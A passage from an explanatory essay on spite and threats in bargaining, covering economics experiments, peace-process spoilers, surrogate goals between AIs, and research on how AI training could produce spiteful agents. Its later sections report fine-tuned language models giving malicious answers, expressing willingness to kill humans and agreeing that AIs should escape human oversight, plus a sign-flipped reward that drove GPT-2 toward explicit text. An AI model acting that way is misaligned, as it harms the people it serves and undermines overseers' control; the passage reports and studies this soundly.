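| He mildly enjoys it | 120 | −70, 750 | −70, 750 |

The new equilibrium fallback makes Carl's threat worthless if he dislikes carrying it out, because he would sell hot dogs at the beach instead, but it doesn't help Rosa if he enjoys it. It also makes a small change in Carl's feelings much more valuable to him. Going from mild dislike to mild enjoyment earns him 510, compared with 20 under the CoCo value.

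A reader of the post worried about this incentive to change one's preferences before bargaining, but thought the argument was weak because the scheme doesn't reward honest reporting anyway. That may be fair for most bargains, but the jump from 240 to 750 is a serious defect when the stakes are large and an agent can edit its own values.

The same reader also objected that an agent can choose any policy, including one of carrying out threats at a loss, so it isn't obvious that such threats are too absurd to count. The reader suggested basing the fallback on what actually happens when negotiations fail. But people never see the outcome of a conflict they avoided, and if the future were divided only once, there would be no past failures to learn from.

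The proposal also has technical gaps. A game may have many correlated equilibria, and the proposal doesn't specify which to use. With more than two parties, a rule of this kind depends on how much each coalition could earn alone, which in turn depends on whether everyone outside it acts together or independently. The post's author calls the whole matter an open question.

David Gauthier excluded coercion more directly. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. Before they bargain, they must respect what he called the Lockean proviso, which forbids making another person worse off than they would have been with no interaction, except where that is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Carl may sell at the beach, since keeping away would cost him money. If he dislikes wrecking stalls, he may not threaten to wreck Rosa's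 as part of the bargain, so her fallback stays at 300.

The proviso has trouble with spoilers because it measures "worse off" in utility. A pure inverter would rather have an empty universe than a happy one, so it can complain that other people make it worse off just by being happy. If Carl enjoys the wrecking, he could say it makes up for some of what he loses by having Rosa around. Dismissing these complaints requires ignoring resentment and cruelty when deciding who is worse off, which is the same exclusion Harsanyi makes.

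Gauthier also has to explain why a strong party would accept the proviso. He answers that other people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. That is a good reason for someone who needs cooperation, but not for a conqueror who can take what he wants, or for a pure inverter, which loses nothing when others refuse to trade with it. It's also unclear why anyone should feel bound by an agreement they would have made in a negotiation that never took place. The designers of an AI could impose Gauthier's baseline, but they would then be relying on a moral judgement about coercion that the bargain was supposed to supply.

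### Making failed bargains less destructive

Even parties who dread conflict can end up in it. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's actions takes each AI a while, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the two demands add up to 120%.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever they were originally going to demand. In an example from the agenda, agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A insists on a 50% share, while B insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Without any change, the device goes off. Instead, each could commit to making the same demand as before, but to fighting for control without the device if the demands clash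 and the other side has made a matching commitment. In another proposal from the agenda, the parties could simulate a war and honour its outcome instead of fighting a real one.

A surrogate goal is a new goal that the potential victim gives itself, or its successor, and that nobody else cares about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. The potential victim then responds to threats to make the sphere just as it would to threats against the things it really values. If it cares very slightly more about preventing the sphere, threateners will prefer to threaten to make it. When such a threat fails and the threatener follows through, it makes the sphere and nobody suffers.

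None of this shifts bargaining power. DiGiovanni counts that as a strength, because neither side has to accept a worse position and the parties needn't agree on what would be fair. It also means a safe Pareto improvement wouldn't help Rosa keep her money, because Carl could threaten her with a sphere and still collect 650.

Spoilers would turn down the exchange. Suppose the victim with the 1% machine persuades the machine's owner to make a sphere instead. If the victim then refuses to pay, a threatener is no worse off, since it gets −0.001 either way. A spoiler's payoff drops from 0.009 to −0.001 because it wanted the suffering itself, so the exchange is not a Pareto improvement when the owner is a spoiler. In principle, offering the sphere could reveal which kind of owner the victim is facing. But if victims pay spoilers and refuse threateners, threateners will learn to turn down the sphere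 too.

Parties who only want resources may also hesitate to join the arrangement. If A knows that a failed bargain will no longer end in disaster, A may demand more, and B would then do better to stay out. A could respond by guaranteeing the same demand it would have made if B hadn't joined. Some researchers want a stronger guarantee, because A might demand 60% whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that B wouldn't join. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would create another bargaining problem.

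*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a scheme in which nobody ends up worse off than if they had given in completely to the other side's demands, and gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part. That guarantee is valuable to an agent with a k of 100, which would lose at most 1 by giving up a good future but 101 if a war ended in universal suffering. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the parties commit simultaneously, that each can check how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects that an opponent who stays out of the scheme will bargain harder against those who take part.

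The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on preventing astronomical suffering from AI, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The researchers want to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and to find out when agents would choose to take part in such improvements. They also want to explain the idea to AI companies and prepare to hand some of the research over to AI systems. They worry that a sensible-looking safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If developers forbid an AI ever to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs kills all the humans, nobody will be left to approve the change.

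This work is still at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports first results from the model tests, but says very limited staff time is the bottleneck. Under its other main agenda, the charity studies how traits such as spitefulness and sadism arise in language models. Its list of publications, *Research*, includes a 2026 post arguing that the usual assumption of equilibrium play in bargaining is confused. If that is right, the equilibrium fallback for Rosa and Carl poorly predicts what agents like them would do.

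### Threats and the value of the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about trade between people with different values, but they think threats could cancel most of the benefit. Suppose threateners carry out enough threats to turn a share f of all resources into suffering, and everything else goes well. By the same arithmetic as in the lottery parliament, an ordinary agent would value the result at

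1 − f(1 + k).

If f is 1%, the future is worth 0.98 when k is 1, 0.89 when k is 10, and −0.01 when k is 100. Yet every threatener might have preferred having its demands met to carrying out its threat.

One analysis assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, and its conclusions depend on the view of value. It finds that a mostly great future is likely if bad things don't weigh much more than good ones and value has an upper limit that applies to the total of good minus bad. Such a future is unlikely if bad things weigh much more. If good and bad have separate limits of equal size, a large civilisation will probably reach both, and the future will have no positive value overall. If only the good has a limit, the future will probably have negative value overall.

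A mostly great future is uncertain at best on views that set no upper limit on value, because people who always want more resources for their own particular purposes gain little from trade. If society could prevent all destructive threats, trade and compromise would fail to bring about a mostly great future only on these views.

These conclusions depend on how many threats fail, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They also point out that threats can do great damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

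They recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires sacrifices. The obvious way is a legal system that punishes extortion, but they aren't sure that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last. Anyone who expected to profit from threats would have a reason to vote against it.

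## Spite among people: bargaining, auctions and peace talks

Whether it makes sense to give in to a threatener depends on how likely the threatener is to want the harm for its own sake. Economists have worked out how genuine hostility would affect ordinary bargains, and have run experiments to see how many people will harm others for no material gain.

### Bargainers who enjoy a deadlock

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model of haggling, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each refusal reduces the pie's value to a fraction δ of what it was. If δ is 0.9, the first player offers 47% and keeps 53%. The second player accepts at once, because refusing and making the next offer would be worth no more than that.

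Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, makes one of the players malicious. This player gets an extra payoff κ in every round in which the other gets nothing, even if the malicious player gets nothing either. If the malicious player moves second, the first player keeps only

(1 − δ − κ) / (1 − δ²).

With δ at 0.9 and κ at 0.05, the other player gets 26% and the malicious player gets 74%. Refusing would give the malicious player 0.05 immediately, plus 90% of the 76% it could claim in the next round, which also comes to about 0.74. The players still agree immediately, so the malicious player never experiences the deadlock it would enjoy. A κ of just 0.005 is enough to cancel the other player's advantage from moving first.

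The Nash solution gives almost the same result. Endless deadlock is worth κ/(1 − δ) to the malicious player, or 0.5 here, and nothing to the other. An equal split of the remaining half leaves them with 75% and 25%. Malice therefore helps the malicious player by improving their fallback, just as spoilers who resent other people's happiness gain when the disagreement point is an empty future. An envious player, by contrast, has no reason to enjoy a deadlock, because they dislike having less than the other player and a deadlock leaves both with nothing.

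If both players are malicious, they together lose 1 − δ of the pie with each round of delay, but each gains a malice payoff. They can still agree if their malice payoffs total less than 1 − δ. Guha (2019), in *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining*, shows that two very malicious and very patient players never agree, even if they know that outsiders will take the pie at a fixed deadline. Fining them for failing to agree makes some players settle, but only at the last moment. Guha offers this as a reason some property disputes never end.

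Patience makes the problem worse because patient parties lose little by delaying. When δ is 0.99, the two malice payoffs need only add up to 0.01 to reach the limit. Parties dividing a future that could last billions of years might lose even less by waiting, so a little malice on both sides could prevent a deal.

Spite can stop trade in a market too. Lombardi and Tonin (2018), in *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents*, describe two sellers who hold one good and two buyers who hold another. The price depends on the total amount each side offers. The buyers badly want at least a little of the sellers' good, so there would be trade if the sellers were indifferent to them. But each seller subtracts half of each buyer's utility from their own, and in the only equilibrium nobody trades. A seller who offers more gives the buyers a better price, and resents that more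 than they value the proceeds. Working through the example's equations shows that subtracting a quarter of each buyer's utility is already enough to make trade impossible.

The way the market sets its price is partly responsible for the lack of trade. Suppose each seller gave one buyer 0.04 units of their good in exchange for 0.15 units of the buyer's. Each buyer would gain 0.05 and each seller about 0.07, even after subtracting for spite, but this market gives the four traders no way to fix such a deal in advance. Kindness can also stop trade here, if one seller holds back to avoid hurting another. According to earlier work that Lombardi and Tonin cite, neither spite nor kindness affects the outcome under perfect competition, where no trader can noticeably change what anyone else gets.

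### Raising the winner's price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Economists like this rule because a selfish bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose one company values a licence at 100 and its rival values it at 80. If both bid honestly, the first company wins and pays 80. But if the rival guesses the first company's bid, the rival can bid 99, which makes the winner pay 99 and loses the rival nothing.

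*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) shows how hard it is to prevent spiteful bidding. Its bidders care first about their own payoff and hurt others only when doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. The paper proves that if honest bidding must always be best, and an honest bidder must never lose by taking part, the only spite-proof rules for selling a single item are "threshold mechanisms". In these, the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a fixed price, and the first to accept gets the item. No bidder can raise another's price, because the seller has set all the prices in advance.

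A threshold mechanism can easily sell to someone who doesn't value the item most. A first bidder who values it at 60 will buy it at a price of 50, even if the next bidder values it at 100. If the seller also insists on treating all bidders alike, or on never selling to anyone but the highest bidder, the only spite-proof rule is never to sell the item. So even when people are too weakly spiteful to accept the smallest loss to themselves, a seller may have to choose between protecting them from one another and treating them equally. The majority that found cruelty slightly nice posed a similar problem for voting rules.

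Companies seem to bid spitefully in practice. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". A court rejected the Cellcom group's appeal. In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom, again for an inferior bundle. Some spectrum auctions have a final round in which a bidder can be sure of keeping what it has already won, so extra bids only raise other bidders' payments.

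These companies also compete for customers, and a rival that has overpaid for its licence may be a weaker competitor. They could therefore have acted for profit, without wishing anyone harm. Laboratory auctions remove this later competition, but in second-price auctions people also bid too much by mistake, for instance because they think a higher bid improves their chances at little cost. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) left second-price auctions out of its analysis for this reason.

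### Paying to destroy other people's money

Experiments in which people can destroy one another's money test for spite more directly. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four at Warwick University. The players first won money by betting. Two in each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, received larger stakes and a bonus, so they had about £11 on average while the others had about £6. Everyone could then anonymously "burn" the others' money, paying between 2p and 25p of their own for each pound burned.

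Burning other players' money could not earn anyone anything, but 62.5% of players did it, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p per pound burned to deter nearly everyone, but it only reduced the amount burned. A player who pays 25p to destroy someone else's pound values that person's loss at least a quarter as much as an equal gain of their own. That weight would be enough to end trade in Lombardi and Tonin's market.

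Most of this was probably not pure spite. Players tended to burn the most money from the richest person, and those without a bonus targeted money that others had received as a gift. Those with a bonus seem to have burned others' money partly because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo largely removed that last motive with a small but real random dictatorship, carrying out the choice of only one player, drawn at random after everyone had decided. Almost half of the players still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings, but three in four again took the most from the richest.

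In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) gave both players the same amount on average to rule out envy. The players, 40 students at Tilburg University, could repeatedly destroy each other's money, at no cost and for no gain. The destruction rate was 8.5% when victims could see what their partner had done. It was almost 40% when a random draw might also have destroyed the money, which gave the culprit an excuse. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) let people play only once and charged them a fifth of the damage they did. In that experiment, 10% of people destroyed money when they had to do it openly, and 25.8% did when they could hide it.

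The hidden version may be the better guide to CEV, where nobody would have to admit their wishes. But if people hold back out of conscience as well as fear of exposure, that restraint is also part of what they want.

### Fear of being hit first

Someone may also destroy a stranger's money because they expect the stranger to do the same. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% of those who destroyed money expected to lose their own, so about 11% of all players destroyed money without expecting an attack. The same calculation gives about 1.4% in the open version.

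Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review experiments that remove the fear of being attacked by letting only one player do damage. In a "first-strike" game by Abbink and de Haan, partners earned money over several rounds, and either could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike back. Simunovic and colleagues ran a simpler, one-round version. Kessler and colleagues and, more recently, Chowdhury and colleagues tested one-sided destruction on its own.

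| Experiment | Destruction when both can strike | Destruction when only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 77.8% | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | about half | 4% |
| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | – | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | – | about 11% |

The first two experiments suggest that nearly all the attacks came from fear. When Simunovic and colleagues added a way to block an attack, most of the people who had struck first defended themselves instead. The other two experiments suggest that perhaps one person in eight will hurt a stranger without being afraid. Chowdhury and colleagues let more than 400 Americans reduce someone else's income at no cost to themselves. Supporters of both main parties destroyed more income when they learned the other person's political affiliation.

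The rate also varies widely with circumstances. In southern Namibia, 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23.3% from better areas. Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, studied more than 10,000 people and found that deciding as part of a group raised destruction from roughly 4% to 13%, mainly because no individual felt responsible. In another experiment, 22% of participants destroyed money in the ordinary game, but none did after hugging each other. Boredom may also matter, since Müller and colleagues cut destruction sharply by giving people something else to do. Describing the money as common property cut it almost to zero.

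Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy someone else's income. The figure was 34% in joy-of-destruction games, where players start out equal, 23% in money-burning games, and 60% in "vendetta" games, in which two players take turns stealing from each other at a loss. They found no sign that journals favour studies reporting more destruction, and published studies reported somewhat less of it than unpublished ones. The basic finding has held up well, but the average is a poor measure of how many people are spiteful because it mixes together so many motives.

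### Objecting to other people's gains

Refusing to let others benefit is a milder kind of hostility than destroying what they have. In a 2002 experiment by Beckman and colleagues, which Guha cites, 50% of subjects opposed changes that would have made others better off and themselves no worse off. These changes were Pareto improvements in terms of money, but not in terms of the objecting subjects' preferences.

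Some people also punish those who help the group. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had students in 16 cities play a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund and then pay to reduce other players' earnings. Many players punished free riders, but some punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and this was far more common in some cities than in others.

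Karakostas and colleagues didn't count experiments of this kind as evidence of spite because the motive is unclear. Someone might punish an average contributor hoping for a larger contribution next time. Jeon and Mago mention that punishers may want status, and note that the same person can be both generous and destructive. In the Namibian study, 16% of those who destroyed a partner's money had also given more than the median player to a common fund. Some people may enjoy having an effect on others, whether good or bad.

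Acting out of a sense of fairness can also look like malice. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Niszczota and Grützner in which people paid to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model to do their work. Someone who resents that shortcut might have no wish to hurt people who didn't take it.

None of these percentages is an estimate of p. The players destroyed only a few pounds or euros, and most of them would presumably be horrified by the suffering that a spoiler wants. The small stakes could also hide some spoilers, since one of Cederborg's fanatics might leave a stranger's five euros alone and still believe that the stranger deserves to burn for ever. The experiments also recorded quick decisions, usually about an anonymous partner. If a hug is enough to remove the wish to do harm, much of it probably wouldn't survive more knowledge and longer thought, but the experiments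 did not test this.

### Support for endless punishment

In a recent online survey in several countries, participants answered questions close to the fanatics' wish: whether they would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether people should create hell if it didn't exist. The researchers kept 1,084 of the 2,980 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. About 10–14% of the remaining Americans and 16–19% of the remaining Chinese participants consistently supported endless extreme punishment.

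Many participants failed the attention checks, so careless answers are a concern. To count as a consistent supporter on the main measure, a participant had to agree with the statement about hell, choose "forever" from a list of 11 durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserved such pain. Few people would do all three by clicking at random, and the share of consistent supporters hardly changed when the researchers included the inattentive participants. Participants may still have answered partly to express anger at murderers or tyrants.

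If 10% of the votes in a lottery parliament belonged to people who wanted everyone else to suffer, a k of 9 would be enough for the others to concede everything. But these respondents want to punish only the people they think deserve it, and some of them put that at just 1% of humanity. For an ordinary agent with a k of 100, a 1% chance of being condemned and a 99% chance of the good future is about as bad as an empty future, and far better than certain punishment. The threat would be much worse if agents also cared about the condemned, or if the supporters condemned more people. A quarter of the Chinese respondents thought that at least 10% of people deserved unbearable pain forever.

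The survey can't show what these people would want after long reflection. One reader suggested gently challenging the most punitive respondents in follow-up interviews to see whether they change their minds. That would be a modest start, since an hour of friendly argument is very different from the extrapolation that CEV requires.

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025) defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, including when the sadist takes no pleasure in it and simply thinks the victim deserves it. Spite is the wish to frustrate what someone else wants. A purely spiteful person might be satisfied with thwarting a rival who never finds out, which a sadist would consider pointless. The essay cites studies in which people who score high on one trait tend to score high on the other. Jeon and Mago report that people who score high on narcissism, Machiavellianism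 and psychopathy destroy more money in experiments.

Such scores can show that one person is more sadistic than another, but not how many people would give up a galaxy of their own to see others suffer. Estimating that number would require knowing r, the value people put on their own harmless projects, which a questionnaire about everyday cruelty doesn't measure.

### Factions that wreck peace agreements

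Peace talks have much higher stakes than any experiment. In Angola in 1992, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected an election result and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists who opposed a peace agreement launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in under three months. Stedman compares these failures with peace processes that survived, and argues that the right response depends on what the spoiler wants and whether its aims can change.

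| Type of spoiler | What it wants | What can work |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific things, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Meeting those demands |
| Greedy | More when the risks are low, less when they are high | Meeting its limited demands while making further fighting costly |
| Total | All the power, whatever the cost | Defeating it or leaving it too weak to do much damage |

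A faction with a limited aim, such as security for its followers, may still refuse to compromise on it and make great sacrifices to get it. But the faction can join the peace if others can meet its demand. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO, which people had called "the Khmer Rouge of Africa", stalled on its promises and threatened to return to war. The United Nations met its costly demands in 1993 and 1994, and RENAMO disarmed, accepted defeat in an election and entered parliament.

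In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge signed a peace agreement, then refused to disband its army and boycotted the election. The peacekeepers used what Stedman calls a "departing-train" strategy. They set a date for the election and made it clear that the process would go ahead with or without the Khmer Rouge. This took away most of the value of holding out, and the peace process survived. The strategy can't be used under a bargaining rule that needs everyone's consent, because the process can't go ahead without the party that is holding out.

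Pressure on one spoiler can strengthen another. In Rwanda, President Habyarimana had signed the peace agreement but was not carrying it out. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he did. The threat also encouraged the extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

Mediators therefore need to know which type of spoiler they face, but they often get this wrong. Stedman calls inducement a "default mode" that mediators use without asking whether it suits the case. Mediators offered Savimbi a continued role in negotiations even after he had gone back to war. According to a summary of Stedman's study from GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, mediators may misjudge a spoiler because, among other reasons, they have made earlier commitments to it, have a policy of assuming good faith, or have interests of their own to protect.

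A faction can also change type when its leader changes. According to Stedman, a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. But Stedman doesn't expect a new leader to help if the followers are the ones who reject peace. Habyarimana was partly afraid that his supporters would attack him if he kept his promises.

Stedman's evidence supports the idea that no concession will satisfy some parties, but his spoilers opposed a particular peace and didn't necessarily want others to suffer. RENAMO accepted a place in parliament, which a pure inverter would have had no use for. The Rwandan extremists come closest to the spoilers of bargaining theory, but in Stedman's account even they carried out the genocide to stop a peace agreement. They may also have acted out of hatred, and the two motives are hard to separate.

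The number of spoilers in Stedman's sense also depends on the deal on offer. He writes that peace processes create spoilers, because a group can undermine a peace only after someone has proposed one. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises a later study's argument that imposed or badly designed peace processes encourage more groups to become spoilers.

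## Spite in AI systems

AI systems may also help decide the future, on behalf of companies, governments or themselves. An AI could be a spoiler even if its owners were decent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) describes how such an AI might come about. It defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences".

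A spiteful agent may want to frustrate everyone, like the spoiler in bargaining theory. Or it may want to hurt only those it thinks have done wrong, like Cederborg's fanatics, or only the members of some group. Punishing cheats purely to deter them doesn't count as spite.

### How training could select for spite

Developers train a modern AI's neural network until it scores well rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may end up with whatever goals led to high scores. Spite could be one of these if only relative scores count. Suppose a training process makes two agents compete and keeps the one with more points. One agent can take 5 points while its rival gets 7, or take 4 while its rival gets 2. The first option gives the agent more points but gets it eliminated. After many such rounds, lowering the rival's score is a good rule of thumb, and the agent may come to value it for its own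 sake, even where it no longer brings any reward. The pressure should be weaker with a thousand competitors, since hurting one rival doesn't help the agent against the other 998.

Spite can also benefit an agent by changing what its opponents do. In the game of chicken, an agent that would visibly enjoy a crash makes other drivers swerve, so a process that selects winners will favour it. A commenter on the forum version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* objected that spite used as a commitment is a means to an end, which the definition of spite rules out, but then found an answer in the evolutionary models that the analysis cites. In those models the agent really wants the crash, and the desire spreads because of its effect on opponents. The desire has this effect only if opponents can see it.

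An AI that learns by imitating people could pick up their vengefulness. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that a general wish to hurt others is rare in humans, but that a wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. People choose punishments more to fit the offence than to prevent future offences, and they take revenge on partners they will never meet again.

Finally, training may fail to correct a cruel rule because the rule is never used. Suppose a group of AIs cooperate because each would punish any cheater forever. If nobody cheats during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so its excessive harshness never lowers anyone's score. The AIs might then use it outside training, where cheating does occur.

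### What spite does to a negotiation

Wars usually destroy things that both sides want, which gives them a reason to settle. Spite weakens that reason, because a spiteful agent minds its own losses less when the other side is losing too, and it values winning more.

Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. The winner would take the remaining 80%, so each AI expects 40% from fighting and will accept any peaceful share above that. Now suppose each AI values an outcome at its own share minus σ times the other's share. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.4σ to each AI, and a peaceful share x is worth x − σ(1 − x). Each will settle only if its share x is at least (0.4 + 0.6σ)/(1 + σ).

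| Weight on the other side's share (σ) | Least that each AI will accept | Shares that both will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | 46.7% to 53.3% |
| 1 | 50% | exactly 50% |
| 1.5 | 52% | none |

When σ is above 1, the two AIs would fight even if each knew exactly what the other wanted. Below 1, a deal is still possible, but spite narrows the range of deals both would accept, so a misjudged demand is more likely to fall outside it. Spite doesn't always lead to war, since an opponent who knows about it may offer more. The researchers also worry that spite could stop AIs with good goals from forming alliances against dangerous ones.

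### Training against spite

Developers could remove some of the pressure towards spite with little effort. They could select agents on absolute scores, reward them for helping others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also filter vengeful behaviour out of the human examples that an AI imitates, or search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. But they would need a test that separates spite from sensible punishment, and they would need to show that the changes don't make the AI much less capable.

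The researchers chose to focus on spite partly because agents tend to protect their own goals. Developers who fail to give an AI the goals they intended might still keep it from being spiteful, and it could stay that way. But this requires some control over a training process that has, by assumption, gone wrong. An AI might form rough motives early in training that later harden into a settled goal, and developers would have to predict both steps. Or the final goal might depend mainly on what training rewards. In that case, fewer contests during training would help, as long as the AI adopts the rewarded goal and doesn't merely act as if it had. The researchers aren't confident that either route will work.

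Removing an AI's spite may also get it worse deals. Suppose in the example that one AI has a σ of 0.5 and its opponent has a σ of 0. They could agree on any split that gives the spiteful AI between 46.7% and 60% of the future, and the Nash solution gives it 53.3%. Removing its spite lowers its share to 50%. If that AI had good goals and its opponent didn't, 3.3% less of the future would go to good goals.

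The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this loss to be small, because opponents may not notice the change or may have committed themselves already. It also expects the measures to matter most where alignment has failed, in which case the AI that gets less has bad goals anyway. But if opponents can't see an AI's spite, it can't make them back down, which would remove one of the main reasons for expecting AIs to be spiteful. The center's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) still treated the side effects as an open problem and described work on tools for checking that measures against traits like spite don't produce worse outcomes.

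### A reward with the wrong sign

An AI could also become hostile through a simple mistake. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue passages in a pleasant tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 such choices were enough for the model to learn to produce text that would get high ratings.

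Training for ratings alone tends to ruin the language, because odd strings of words can earn high scores. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's word choices moved away from ordinary GPT-2's. If R is the predicted rating, D the distance from the original model and β the strength of the penalty, the model was maximising

R − βD.

During a rewrite of the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the whole expression gives −R + βD, which rewards the model for abandoning normal English and should produce gibberish. But the bug flipped the sign of the penalty too. The natural reading is that the two flips cancelled for that term and left

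−R − βD.

Training now pushed the model toward the text that people would rate lowest, while keeping its English fluent. Raters had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. OpenAI proposed letting any rater halt the training, much as a cord lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

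An AI with a random goal would usually be a merely different agent, which might take everything but would gain nothing from anyone's suffering. An inverted goal still encodes everything people care about, but an AI pursuing it would seek the opposite. If the worst future is 100 times as bad as a good future is good (k = 100), a 1-in-101 chance of a perfectly inverted goal would reduce the expected value of the future to zero, while the same chance of a random goal would reduce it by only about 1%.

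The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* says that its writer had thought of outcomes worse than death as a kind of Pascal's mugging before reading about OpenAI's bug. The incident shows that an ordinary mistake can invert a goal without breaking the system. But the bug inverted a rating for short pieces of text, so the worst GPT-2 could produce was obscene prose. Flipping the reward of an AI that writes software would presumably make it write bad software. The danger grows as a reward comes closer to measuring everything people value, so a sign error would do the most harm if developers had nearly solved the problem of giving an AI good goals.

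### Malice after narrow training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious replies to questions about unrelated subjects, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes it as expressing a willingness to harm and kill humans. The training examples did not mention harming or killing humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

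*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples of them.

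Rates of misaligned answers vary a great deal. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that also reached 40% misaligned answers and stayed coherent in 99% of its answers.

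Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, with ten answers to each free-form question. They measured how much worse the behaviour became as a share of the maximum possible, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions barely changed, so the wrong answers caused the effect.

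The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but Qwen's result may have a technical cause, because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from damage to the model. On the eight questions that most earlier studies used, training on insecure code produced a bad-answer rate of 0.00 across these models, so even the original method doesn't work on every model.

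Giving a misaligned answer is also very different from wanting people to suffer. Of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used, ten are about health, seven ask for help that invites unethical advice, and only three ask for the model's opinion of humans. Telling someone to rob a bank is reckless or callous, but not necessarily spiteful. Domingues and colleagues have a category called "anti-human sentiment", on which Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.35. Its 402 items ask whether the model agrees, for example, that AIs should escape human oversight or that they know better than people. An agent whose goals merely differ from ours would also agree if it wanted power. The threats to kill are closer to spite, but no one in these experiments asked a model what it would give up to carry them out.

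### Rivals, splits and punishments

Games with payoffs come closer to measuring that. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose how many points they and another model would get. Each model chose once, then learned whether it was ahead or behind and could change its mind, then saw a move that the researchers had made up for the other model and could change again. With 56 pairings and 16 situations, this gave 896 conversations for each of three tables of payoffs. One table was:

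| Option | Points for the model choosing | Points for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

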